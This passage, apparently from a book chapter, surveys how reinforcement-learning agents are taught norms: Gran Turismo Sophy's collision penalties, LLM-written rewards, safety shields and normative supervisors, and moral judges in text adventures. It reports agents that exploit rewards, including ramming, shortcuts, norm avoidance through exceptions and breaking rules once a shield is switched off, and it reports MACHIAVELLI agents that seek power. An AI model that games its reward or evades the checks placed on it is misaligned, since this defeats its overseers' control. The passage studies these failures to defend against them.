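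In the second line, cᵢ is 1 if the agent is touching car i, aᵢ is 1 if that car is ahead, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the two cars. Because the difference is squared, hitting a car while going 10 metres per second faster than it reduces the reward 25 times as much as hitting it while going 2 metres per second faster. The team singled out collisions with a car ahead because they often made that car lose control and often brought a penalty from the stewards.

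Wurman and colleagues used the unsporting penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. It applies when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or when it collides in a curve, unless an opponent ran into the back of it. They had first tried raising the any-collision penalty there, which made the agent very timid.

The reward weights of a later Sony AI agent help show why one penalty was not enough. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a car trained to race from a camera view, with a reward based on Sophy's. The agent earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 3 for each metre gained on a nearby rival. It loses 6 points for each tenth of a second in contact with another car, plus an amount that grows with the square of the difference in speed.

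Suppose this agent shoves a rival from 5 metres ahead to 20 metres behind, and the contact lasts three tenths of a second. It gains up to 75 points for passing and loses 18 in fixed penalties, so without the speed-based penalty it would come out up to 57 points ahead. A fixed penalty of 25 points per tenth of a second would cancel the gain. But the agent would then lose points at the same rate whenever another car pushed against it, and the surest way to avoid that is to stay away from other cars. A penalty that depends on the kind of contact can deter the shove without deterring close racing.

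The small penalty for any collision closes the loopholes, since every contact lowers the agent's reward. It is unfair by a steward's standards, because it also penalizes the agent for other drivers' mistakes, but it is small enough that an agent with good control of the car can still race closely.

Both agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9896 every tenth of a second, so a reward a full lap away counts for almost nothing. The penalties therefore had to outweigh the metres an agent could gain in the next few seconds, rather than the value of a finishing position.

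Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training agents without some or all of them. Each agent's team of four drove ten seven-lap races at Sarthe against four copies of the version of Sophy that raced in October 2021. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how many penalties a steward might give. Agents trained without the any-collision penalty, or without any collision penalties at all, were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged both much too unsportsmanlike. As with Neufeld's Pac-Man, only the penalties restrained the agents.

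### How opponents changed what the same reward taught

The final reward penalized any collision, much like the penalty that had made the first agents timid. Sony AI says the final agent avoided this timidity because it had become better at driving near other cars and had better opponents to train against.

Part of the improvement came from changing what the agent could perceive. An early version measured the distance to other cars along a fan of virtual rays, which left blind spots between the rays and did not directly show how fast a car was moving. A second version divided the area around the agent into a grid, but it missed a car when two were in the same cell, and the agent's estimates jumped when a car crossed a boundary. The final version listed the nearby cars ahead and behind in order, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each. These measurements matter because a driver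 who cannot tell that the car in front is slowing down can avoid hitting it only by staying far back.

The choice of training opponents mattered for a similar reason. Many game-playing programs learn by playing copies of themselves, but copies of Sophy all brake at nearly the same point. An agent that has only followed copies of itself is not prepared for a person who brakes earlier. The team therefore trained Sophy against a mix of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

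To measure the effect, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the October version of Sophy. All used the same kind of reward:

| Opponents in training | Result against the October version |
|---|---|
| Built-in drivers only | Middling team scores and many collisions that the agents may have caused |
| Agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive; the agents avoided other cars |
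| Mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents | Best on both team score and collisions |

The agents in the first row, too, were penalized for contact in training. They had learned to avoid it with the few kinds of driver they knew, but they hit drivers whose moves they could not anticipate. They may have lacked skill rather than restraint, since a steward cannot easily tell a driver who misjudges a gap from one who does not care about it. The agents in the second row had learned that being near another car usually ended in a collision, so they kept away.

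Some situations came up too rarely in ordinary races for the agent to learn from them. To overtake by slipstream, for example, a car has to follow another closely down a long straight, which might not happen once in a whole race. A retired competitive driver helped the team choose the situations most likely to decide a race on each track. The team then started the agent in many variations of these, including crowded starts and difficult corners, and in general scenarios with no opponents or with one, two, three or seven nearby. The agent practised all of them throughout training rather than one after another.

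Even so, random swings in the mix of training data could make the agent lose a skill it had learned. The team stored experience from different scenarios in separate tables and drew a fixed share of the training data from each, which made the agent's skills more stable.

Sony AI also published an interactive plot of the agent's estimates of future reward, with Sophy beside another car on a straight. As the reader moves Sophy closer to the rival, the estimate for driving straight stays high, but the estimate for steering into the rival drops sharply. An agent that had learned to avoid all nearby cars would also give a low estimate for driving straight. The plot covers a single moment in one race, but it suggests that this policy distinguishes between being close to a car and hitting it.

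### The two races against champions

Sophy raced as a team of four against the same four human players in July and October 2021, on the same three tracks with the same cars. Drivers earned from 10 points for first place down to 1 for eighth, and points counted double at Sarthe.

| Event | Sophy | Humans | Rulings on contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 70 | 86 | Sophy: two infractions and one warning. Humans: one infraction |
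| 21 October | 104 | 52 | At Sarthe, which had the most incidents, Sophy: two penalties. Humans: one penalty and two warnings |

Both sides also received smaller penalties in October for leaving the track. There were too few penalties to show which team drove more cleanly, but Sophy's total was in the same range as the champions', and the score improved in October without an obvious rise in penalties for contact.

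Excessive caution contributed to the July defeat. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes how one of the Sophy cars passed Tomoaki Yamanaka on the last lap at Sarthe, then braked and let him through when he tried to repass on the next straight. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of being challenged after a pass. Sophy also drove too slowly when a car was about 60 metres ahead, because it had rarely practised at that distance. It was relying on a general signal that a car was somewhere in front, instead of on the car's distance.

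The team removed that signal, added practice at those distances, trained opponents that were faster and well behaved, and added tests for needless braking. In October a Sophy car passed Yamanaka in almost the same place, held its line when the two were nearly wheel to wheel, and won the race. Penalties alone could not have taught the agent to hold its ground, because they only discourage contact. It also needed opponents that pressed it without crashing into it.

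### People chose the policies that raced

The reward did not settle Sophy's conduct by itself. After lap times stopped improving, further training still produced policies that differed slightly, one better at passing and another better in a difficult corner. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies and chose among them in stages:

1. A program filtered the policies by lap time, collisions and time off the course.
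2. The survivors went through tests of particular skills, such as race starts and slipstream passes.
3. A committee looked at the results, plots and videos and picked a small group that seemed the most competitive and best behaved.
4. The policies in this group raced each other, and the committee chose those with the best chance of winning while keeping penalties low.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced the finalists, and their opinions counted towards the decision.

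The people sometimes found problems that the automatic tests had missed. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) mentions agents that timidly moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance. This had never happened in races against other programs.

Selection was especially important for the start at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. Eight copies of Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but there was always a fair amount of bumping when human drivers took part. The team tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that the test drivers accepted and didn't lose too many places. In October the cars used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The leading Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first bends, slid off and fell to last place, but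 it recovered to win.

Selection was only partly responsible for the results. When Sony AI compared training opponents, it used the last policy from each training run rather than a hand-picked one, and the agents trained against mixed opponents still came out best. The reward and the training produced fairly well-behaved policies, and people then removed those with faults that no penalty covered, such as aggressive blocking. None of the eight terms in the published reward penalises a car for blocking without contact, and the passing reward encourages it to defend.

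### What the races did not test

Racing against human drivers tested Sophy in new conditions, since it had trained only against programs. But it raced in the same game, with tracks and cars it had practised on. Its good conduct there is no evidence of how it would behave in a real car or in a competition with different etiquette.

The races also did not show what would happen if contact were no longer penalized. Every contact was penalized in training, so Sophy, like the agent in *Parenting*, never had the chance to learn that breaking a norm sometimes brings no penalty. A stronger test would continue training without the penalties and measure how quickly the ramming returned.

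### From a research agent to a commercial one

In February 2023, Sony AI and Polyphony Digital released Sophy to the public in Gran Turismo 7 for the PlayStation 5, for a limited time and on four circuits. Version 2.0 became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players choose tracks and adjust cars in custom races. Version 3.0 arrived in a paid expansion in December 2025.

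The commercial agent serves a different purpose, because most players want an enjoyable race more than a champion-level opponent. Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 for greater sportsmanship, but its 2026 history of the project gives no collision figures for any commercial version.

The reward has kept its basic design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) lists the terms used for a recent Sophy agent, including a constant penalty for any collision and a complex rule that tries to determine who was at fault. If it was the agent, the rule deducts the square of the difference in velocity. Sony AI thus went back to judging fault but kept the small general penalty to cover the rule's mistakes.

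Later experiments also give some idea of what good conduct costs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned the weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 comparisons between pairs of recorded drives. They did this once with a preference for aggressive driving and once for timid driving. The resulting agents started last against 19 built-in drivers at Sarthe, in each of 552 cars:

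| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near zero | More collisions and time off the track; no significantly better finish |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions and overtaking attempts; significantly worse finish |

Removing the collision penalty gained the aggressive agents little, because heavy contact can spin the attacker's car as well as the victim's. Following the norm may therefore hurt agents' results only slightly in these races. But the comparison is imperfect. The researchers selected the aggressive policies that scored highest on measures such as the number of collisions, rather than those that finished best. The timid agents lost their reward for overtaking as well as facing a larger penalty, so their poor finishes cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

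### Reward functions from language models

Sony AI's specialists spent years refining Sophy's reward. Ma and colleagues tried to replace that work with a one-line instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model, GPT-4o, wrote ten reward functions in code. A filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs using video and race data. One of the researchers then watched the winner and wrote comments, which went into the prompt for the next round. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent for longer.

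The team measured sportsmanship by two figures: the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the course. They added the second because some agents gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. To set the limits, they trained five Sophy agents and took the highest value of each figure among them. The table covers ten complete runs of each method:

| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs that finished higher than Sophy on average |
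|---|---|---|
| Several reward functions a round, with human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One reward function a round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Several reward functions a round, with a language model's comments | 3 | 1 |

The language models included a term for avoiding collisions in all 200 reward functions that the researchers examined from the first method. But without a person, the models had no reliable way to detect that an agent was still driving badly and rebalance the reward. In one follow-up test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward function until it agreed almost perfectly with a good one. The new agent finished higher but collided more.

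Staying within these limits is also a weaker result than satisfying a steward. Time in contact does not depend on who was at fault, and it misses a driver who blocks dangerously without touching anyone. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 test races, ranked by performance, so the results may leave out some of its worst races. All the tests used one car on one track against the game's built-in drivers.

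### Adjusting a finished policy

Retraining an agent takes a lot of compute, and a user who wants to add a rule may not have the agent's original reward. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a rule to the first version of Sophy without retraining it or using that reward. Sophy often drove over the grass at the edge of the track, which works in the simulator but would be dangerous on real grass, where grip varies. The goal was for Sophy to stay on the course and remain fast.

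Their method leaves the policy unchanged and adds a planner that runs while the car is driving. At each step:

1. The planner uses Sophy's policy to propose a sequence of actions for the next stretch of road.
2. It makes many variations of the sequence by adding random changes.
3. A model of the car's motion predicts where each variation would lead.
4. The planner scores every variation and combines them, giving the best ones most weight.
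5. The car carries out the first action of the combined sequence, and the process starts again.

The score of a sequence is

S = Σ γᵗ [r(new) + ω log π(u|x)]

where r(new) is the reward for the added rule, here staying on the course, and π(u|x) is how likely Sophy's policy was to choose action u in state x. The weight ω sets how closely the planner sticks to Sophy's own driving. The second term stands in for the original reward, which the planner never sees: an action that Sophy would probably have taken is likely to be a good one for racing.

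| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the course |
|---|---|---|
| Sophy alone | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| Sophy with the planner | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| The same, after updating the motion model | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| A policy retrained over 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

The updated planner removed about 95% of the off-course steps and added about five seconds a lap. Retraining produced a driver that complied better but was much more conservative, 12 seconds slower than Sophy. When Wang and colleagues left out the term for Sophy's own preferences, the car ran off the course at the first corner and never finished a lap.

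Sony AI says the method needs as few as 100 laps of data, but that figure covers only the update to the motion model, which had already trained on roughly 2,000 laps. Even the combined total is far below 80,000 laps.

The experiment concerned the edge of the track, which is fixed. A planner for etiquette would also have to predict how other drivers will react, and it would need a reward for sportsmanship, so its designers would again have to define a foul. The added rule also exists only in the planner and doesn't change Sophy's policy, so the car will drive over the grass again if someone switches the planner off.

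## Shields that block forbidden actions

A shield blocks or replaces forbidden actions, so it can prevent violations from the first step of training, before a penalty has taught the agent anything. This is stricter than the planner used to keep Gran Turismo Sophy off the grass, which weighed the new rule against Sophy's own preferences, so the car still left the course occasionally. But an agent that is always stopped from breaking a norm may never learn to follow it, and the problem will go unnoticed until the shield is removed.

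### Building a shield from a rule

A programmer could write a shield by hand as a list of forbidden moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to generate one automatically from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

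The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Two of the tank's rules are:

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The first rule requires the level to stay below 100 litres at every step. Under the second, if the valve is open at one second and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The method handles rules that forbid something from ever happening, such as "Pac-Man never eats a ghost." Any violation of such a rule shows up within a finite time. The rule "A sales agent who misleads a customer eventually corrects the mistake" doesn't qualify, because the correction could still come later.

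The designer then supplies a model of what the environment might do. In the model of the tank, water leaves at 0 to 1 litres a second and, when the valve is open, enters at 1 to 2. The model must include every event that could lead to a violation, but it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, such as how much energy the heater uses at each level, which the agent learns by trial and error.

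From the rules and the model, a program builds a game in which the environment makes the worst move that the model allows. The program then looks for the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can keep the rules for ever, whatever the environment does:

1. It starts with every state in which the agent has broken no rule.
2. It removes each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent with no action leading back into the set.
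3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove, since each removal can trap further states.

The finished shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the winning region. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres while none flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit.

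Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to an unavoidable violation. But the shield's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow even if the shield works as designed.

### Why blocking the last step can be too late

A simpler shield that checks only whether the next action breaks the rule can step in too late. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must slow down long before it reaches a cliff. If the car travels at 50 metres a second and can lose 10 metres a second of speed every second, it needs 125 metres to stop. A shield that makes a decision every tenth of a second, as Sophy does, and looks one step ahead would step in 5 metres from the edge, when no available action can prevent the fall.

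Once Pac-Man is trapped between two edible ghosts, blocking his next move cannot stop him from eating one. A shield with a winning region would act earlier, perhaps by keeping him out of narrow corridors or away from the power pellet that makes the ghosts edible.

Planning for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious. If the model allows for the car in front crashing and stopping instantly, a shield against ramming must keep the agent 125 metres behind it at that speed, which rules out close racing. If the designer instead assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than its tyres allow, the agent can follow much more closely, but the guarantee no longer covers a rival that hits a wall.

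### Removing actions or replacing them

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, replacing any unsafe choice with a safe action. A post-posed shield also works on a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a shield replaces an agent's action during training, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the original action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the unsafe choice or giving it the reward that the safe substitute earned. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe choices, and if unsafe choices earn the substitute's reward, the best policy is likely to include them because the shield turns them into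 safe ones.

The shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in small grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. In several of these tasks the agent learned faster because it spent less time on failures. But crashing lost points in the grid worlds and the driving simulation, so the score already penalized what the shield blocked. Those results provide little evidence about environments that reward violations.

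### Normative supervisors

Temporal logic works well for hazards but less well for norms with exceptions, or for duties that arise only after someone breaks another rule, such as the duty to drive slowly after leaving the lane. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues argue in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) that linear temporal logic cannot properly express such duties, and they use defeasible deontic logic instead. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion, as when a permission makes an exception to a prohibition.

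The same team introduced its normative supervisor, a module built around a theorem prover for this logic, in an earlier paper. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached it to a Pac-Man agent that had already finished training. At each step:

1. The supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is edible, and the moves available.
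2. It translates this information into logical facts and combines them with the norms. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Others define what counts as eating: moving north does, for example, if an edible ghost is in the cell to the north or right beside it.
3. The theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor takes those moves off the list, and Pac-Man's policy picks the one it rates highest from the rest.

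The supervisor checks each move during the game rather than computing a winning region beforehand. A designer can change the norms without rebuilding anything, but the supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from a trap.

Sometimes every available move breaks a norm. The supervisor then looks for the least bad one. It supposes in turn that Pac-Man is obliged to make each move, and counts how many rules then apply and how many the obligation defeats:

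score = rules applied − rules defeated

The policy chooses among the moves with the highest score. If Pac-Man is stuck between two edible ghosts, he eats whichever his policy selects. The team took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher. When commands of the Vedas conflicted, he preferred the norm that conflicted with the fewest others. But counting treats every rule as equally serious, so a designer who writes one norm as two rules gives it twice the weight.

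Neufeld and colleagues tested two sets of rules in the full-sized maze. The "vegan" rules forbid eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" rules forbid eating only the blue one. The table shows 100 games for each arrangement, all with a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
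| Vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, plus a rule about dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor saves a report of each violation, which helped the researchers find situations it could not handle. Pac-Man could get cornered by the blue ghost, or he could reach a power pellet and the ghost in the same move. In the second case, the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The researchers identified four places in the maze where this could happen and added a rule that kept Pac-Man out of them when a ghost was near. They did by hand, for four places, what computing a winning region does for a whole environment. The average number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.01 to zero, but that is a difference of one ghost in 100 games, which could easily be luck.

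Neufeld and colleagues did not reproduce the perfect vegan record in a longer test. Over 1,000 games, a supervised ghost-hunting agent ate about 43 ghosts, compared with about 1,740 for the same policy without the supervisor. The average score fell from 1,607.6 to 1,209.9, while the share of games won barely changed. The supervisor prevented about 98% of the violations but did not change the underlying policy's preference for eating ghosts.

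Exceptions allow such a policy to engage in norm avoidance, the problem raised by Alcaraz. For example, a supervisor that correctly applies a self-defence exception would let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts in emergencies he created himself. Alcaraz's 2026 "Pinocchio" pipeline also places normative advisers over a reinforcement learning agent.

### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues combined two complete policies instead of filtering the moves of one. They trained the first on the game score and the second on a reward function inferred from the demonstrations, in which Pac-Man eats no ghosts. At every step, an orchestrator chooses which policy controls Pac-Man. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which option yields the most reward in each kind of situation. The designer decides how much weight it gives to the game score and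 to the inferred reward. The orchestrator can use the score-seeking policy to collect dots and switch to the norm-keeping one when an edible ghost is close.

This approach, called policy orchestration, does not require anyone to write the norm in logic, and an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. But the orchestrator is also trained, so it cannot guarantee that the agent follows the norm. If its weights favour the score too heavily, it will learn to leave the score-seeking policy in control when a blue ghost comes near. Neufeld and colleagues also object that the ethical reasoning stays partly implicit, since the system cannot cite a norm to justify a move.

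### The case that a shielded agent has no reason to learn the norm

A supervisor attached to a finished policy obviously teaches it nothing. An agent that trains behind a shield could learn the norm from it, but there is an argument that it has no reason to:

1. Training changes a policy only through the rewards that follow the agent's choices.
2. When the agent chooses a forbidden action, the shield carries out a permitted one, and the agent receives the reward for that.
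3. The forbidden choice therefore earns as much as the permitted one.
4. So training gives the agent no reason to prefer the permitted action.
5. Without the shield, the forbidden action earns more. An agent that still chooses it will break the norm, and an agent that continues training will learn to choose it.

Suppose a Pac-Man agent's expected score is 260 points if it steps onto a blue ghost and 95 if it goes around. A shield that always sends the agent around will bring its estimate for stepping onto the ghost to 95 as well. The two choices are then tied, so which one the finished policy contains is a matter of chance. If someone then removes the shield and training continues, the estimate for stepping onto the ghost rises to 260.

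The second premise does not fit a preemptive shield, because the agent never gets to choose a forbidden action, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value. If all estimates start at zero and the permitted moves earn points, the forbidden move looks worse, and the agent may avoid it even after the shield is removed. In a maze where every step loses a point and nothing earns any, the permitted moves have negative estimates, so the forbidden move looks best. The agent's behavior without the shield therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value unrelated to the norm. A neural network can also change its estimate for an untried action while learning about others, which makes the behavior even harder to predict.

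The argument shows only that the agent has no incentive to learn the norm. The agent may still learn it by accident, so results should differ between training runs.

### Testing agents with the filter off

Run-time assurance is the engineering term for a program that monitors a controller's actions and changes the unsafe ones. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines how these filters affect learning. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and reward, and tested every finished agent 100 times with the filter on and with it off.

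The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The main rule in docking is a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches its target, from about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres to about 0.24 at 20 metres. Speeding can increase an agent's return, because discounting makes an early docking worth more than a late one.

The researchers compared two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from actions its current policy chose, while SAC can also learn from older experience and rewards varied behaviour. The SAC agents rarely learned to dock, so most of the useful evidence on docking comes from the PPO agents.

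Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to depend on the filter. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs, PPO agents docked in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. In three dimensions, the same filter gave rates of 50% and 44%, and on the pendulum the agents always succeeded with or without the filter. Even within one combination, some seeds produced dependent agents and others did not, as we would expect from the argument about ties.

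An agent can depend on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. PPO agents trained with another of the filters docked in 85% of two-dimensional tests with it and 83% without it. But they had not learned to keep the speed limit, and with the filter off they broke the safety limits on about 155 steps per episode, out of an average of 230.

Agents can also come to depend on a filter when breaking the rule earns no extra reward. In some runs, the program recorded the filter's correction as the agent's own choice, so the agent received no information about the unsafe action it had chosen. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but with it off, episodes ended after 65 steps on average, even though the reward favored keeping the pendulum upright.

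### Penalising interventions

One reply to the argument is to break the tie by giving the agent a small penalty whenever the shield steps in. In principle, any penalty above zero is enough while the shield is on, because another policy could choose the substitute actions itself and get the same native return without the penalty. The penalty does not have to outweigh the reward for a violation, because the agent does not receive that reward when the shield blocks the violation.

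The results were mixed. PPO agents were trained with and without a penalty for interventions, then tested with the filter off. The table shows the number of steps per episode in which they broke the safety limits. Two of the filters switch to a backup controller at the last moment, and two make the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. Filters of both kinds either use a safe region the designer defined in advance or work out what is safe by simulating the backup controller.

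| Filter used in training | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, region defined in advance | 154.9 | 1.2 | 134.2 | 1.0 |
| Backup controller, simulated | 147.8 | 147.6 | 152.0 | 1.2 |
| Smallest correction, region defined in advance | 126.8 | 152.8 | 133.4 | 6.0 |
| Smallest correction, simulated | 114.9 | 156.4 | 90.0 | 77.6 |

The penalty nearly eliminated violations in three of the eight cases and greatly reduced them in a fourth. It did little or nothing in the others, possibly because it was so small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points. In two dimensions, the penalised agents in the second row averaged 108 interventions per episode, so they lost about 0.11 points, compared with the 1 point they could earn for docking. An optimal agent would still avoid that loss, but random differences between episodes can easily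 hide such a small signal from a learning algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

The intervention penalty may not be the only reason for the successes, either. With the filter in the first row switched on, agents trained in two dimensions without that penalty had an average return of −22.5. Only the test score's deductions for speeding could have brought the return so low, so the filter must have let some speeding through. Agents trained with the penalty also faced those deductions, which start at 0.1 points a step, and may have learned more from them than from the penalty.

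Agents trained with no filter and an ordinary penalty for speeding broke the limits on only about one step per episode in both docking tasks. When Hamilton and colleagues tested agents without a filter, those trained this way were consistently among the best. They recommend combining a filter with an intervention penalty where violations during training are unacceptable. For a game or a simulator, where a violation in training harms nobody, their results favour using the speeding penalty without a filter.

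### Fading the shield out

A designer can also withdraw the shield during training, so that the agent starts to experience the results of its own choices. Carr, Junges and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022) tried this in six grid worlds where the agent cannot see its full situation. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is, and in another it has to reach a goal without meeting patrolling robots. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. To build it, the designer needs to know which events are possible but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

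The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In some runs the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. In others they began to apply it at random from that point, with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The figures are averages over the six tasks, and an episode can contain at most one violation:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
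| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agents broke the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. With the shield on, they had learned where the goal was but not which actions to avoid. Fading the shield out let them learn this gradually, while it still prevented most failures.

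Those agents learned from their mistakes because the mistakes reduced their reward. In four of the six tasks, the reward function deducts 10 or 1,000 points for a bad outcome such as stepping on a trap. The shield therefore blocked actions that the agent would have learned to avoid from the reward alone. In Pac-Man, by contrast, the agent would earn 200 points the first time a fading shield let it eat a ghost, so it would learn to hunt ghosts, and would learn faster as the shield faded.

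Fading the shield can still be useful in such a game if the designer penalises the violations that get through. The shield makes early training safer, but the agent has to learn the norm from the penalty. Once the shield is gone, the penalty has to be as large as it would be for an agent that was never shielded.

### Keeping the shield for good

Alshiekh and colleagues hold that what an agent has learned may not matter if its shield is never disabled. This makes sense wherever someone can write down the rule, model the environment and make sure that nobody turns the shield off. The X-62A, an experimental fighter jet that AI agents have flown, also has safety systems that back up its pilots.

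An agent can still perform badly under a permanent shield if it has learned nothing about the norm. In the small Pac-Man maze, Neufeld put a supervisor over the agent trained on the score alone. The agent ate no ghosts, but its share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 441.71 to 25.22. It was still pursuing points that the supervisor would never let it collect. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that reaches the boundary of private land before finding out that it may not enter. The car then has to turn back and find another route, when it could have planned a permitted one from the start.

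The agent trained with penalties won nearly twice as many games under the same supervisor. During training, the supervisor had judged this agent's moves without blocking them, so the agent was penalized for its violations. It learned to plan around the norm in most games, and the supervisor caught nearly all the remaining violations.

These experiments are more relevant to norms that lower an agent's score than the docking and pendulum results, which come from control tasks with no opponent. But the Pac-Man ghosts move at random and the patrols in Carr and colleagues' grid worlds follow fixed routes, so neither adapts to the shielded agent. A human racing driver could learn that a shielded car always backs off to keep its stopping distance, and could cut in front of it at every corner, so that the car never breaks the norm but loses the race. To prevent this, the designer would need to model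 what rivals are likely to do as well as what they could do, and a shield that relies on such a model can fail when a rival does something unlikely.

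## Moral judges in text adventure games

A shield needs a rule that a program can check. Nobody has written such a rule for cruelty or betrayal in a story, where a player may have thousands of actions to choose from. Researchers who work with text adventures therefore use learned judges, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless".

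A text adventure describes a scene in words, and the player types a command or picks an action from a list. The games award points for advancing the plot, which often involves theft, violence or betrayal. Because the program determines what each action does, people can label the actions in advance. The games also give different teams a common test. Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams in this field rarely shared test settings and generally compared their agents with ones that had no ethics.

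### Labelling the games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games made by Infocom in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and lying as 1. Researchers use the labels to evaluate agents, which normally don't see them.

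Expert players wrote walkthroughs that reach the full score in each game, and 17.2% of the actions that the games reward in them are labeled immoral. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene and nothing for helping an old man in another.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. Agents pick actions from a list, so they don't have to invent commands. The labels cover 13 kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and killing, as well as harm to other characters' wellbeing and four forms of power. They found that agents trained to maximise reward tended to seek power and behave unethically. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained the benchmark's Q-learning agent on ten of the games. It earned 29.7% of the available points,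 compared with 12.0% for an agent choosing at random, but committed 62% more violations than the random agent.

### Lowering the value of an action

Hendrycks and colleagues built what they call an artificial conscience for a Q-learning agent. Their judge was RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on short everyday scenarios labelled as right or wrong. When the agent considers a command such as "steal lamp", the program gives the judge the sentence "I steal lamp." and gets back a score f(a) for how immoral the action is. The agent then compares its options using

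Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − B if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

where Q(s, a) is the agent's usual estimate of future points, τ is a threshold and B is 10, enough to rule out nearly every action the judge flags. This is called policy shaping. Unlike a penalty in the reward, the deduction applies the first time the agent considers an action.

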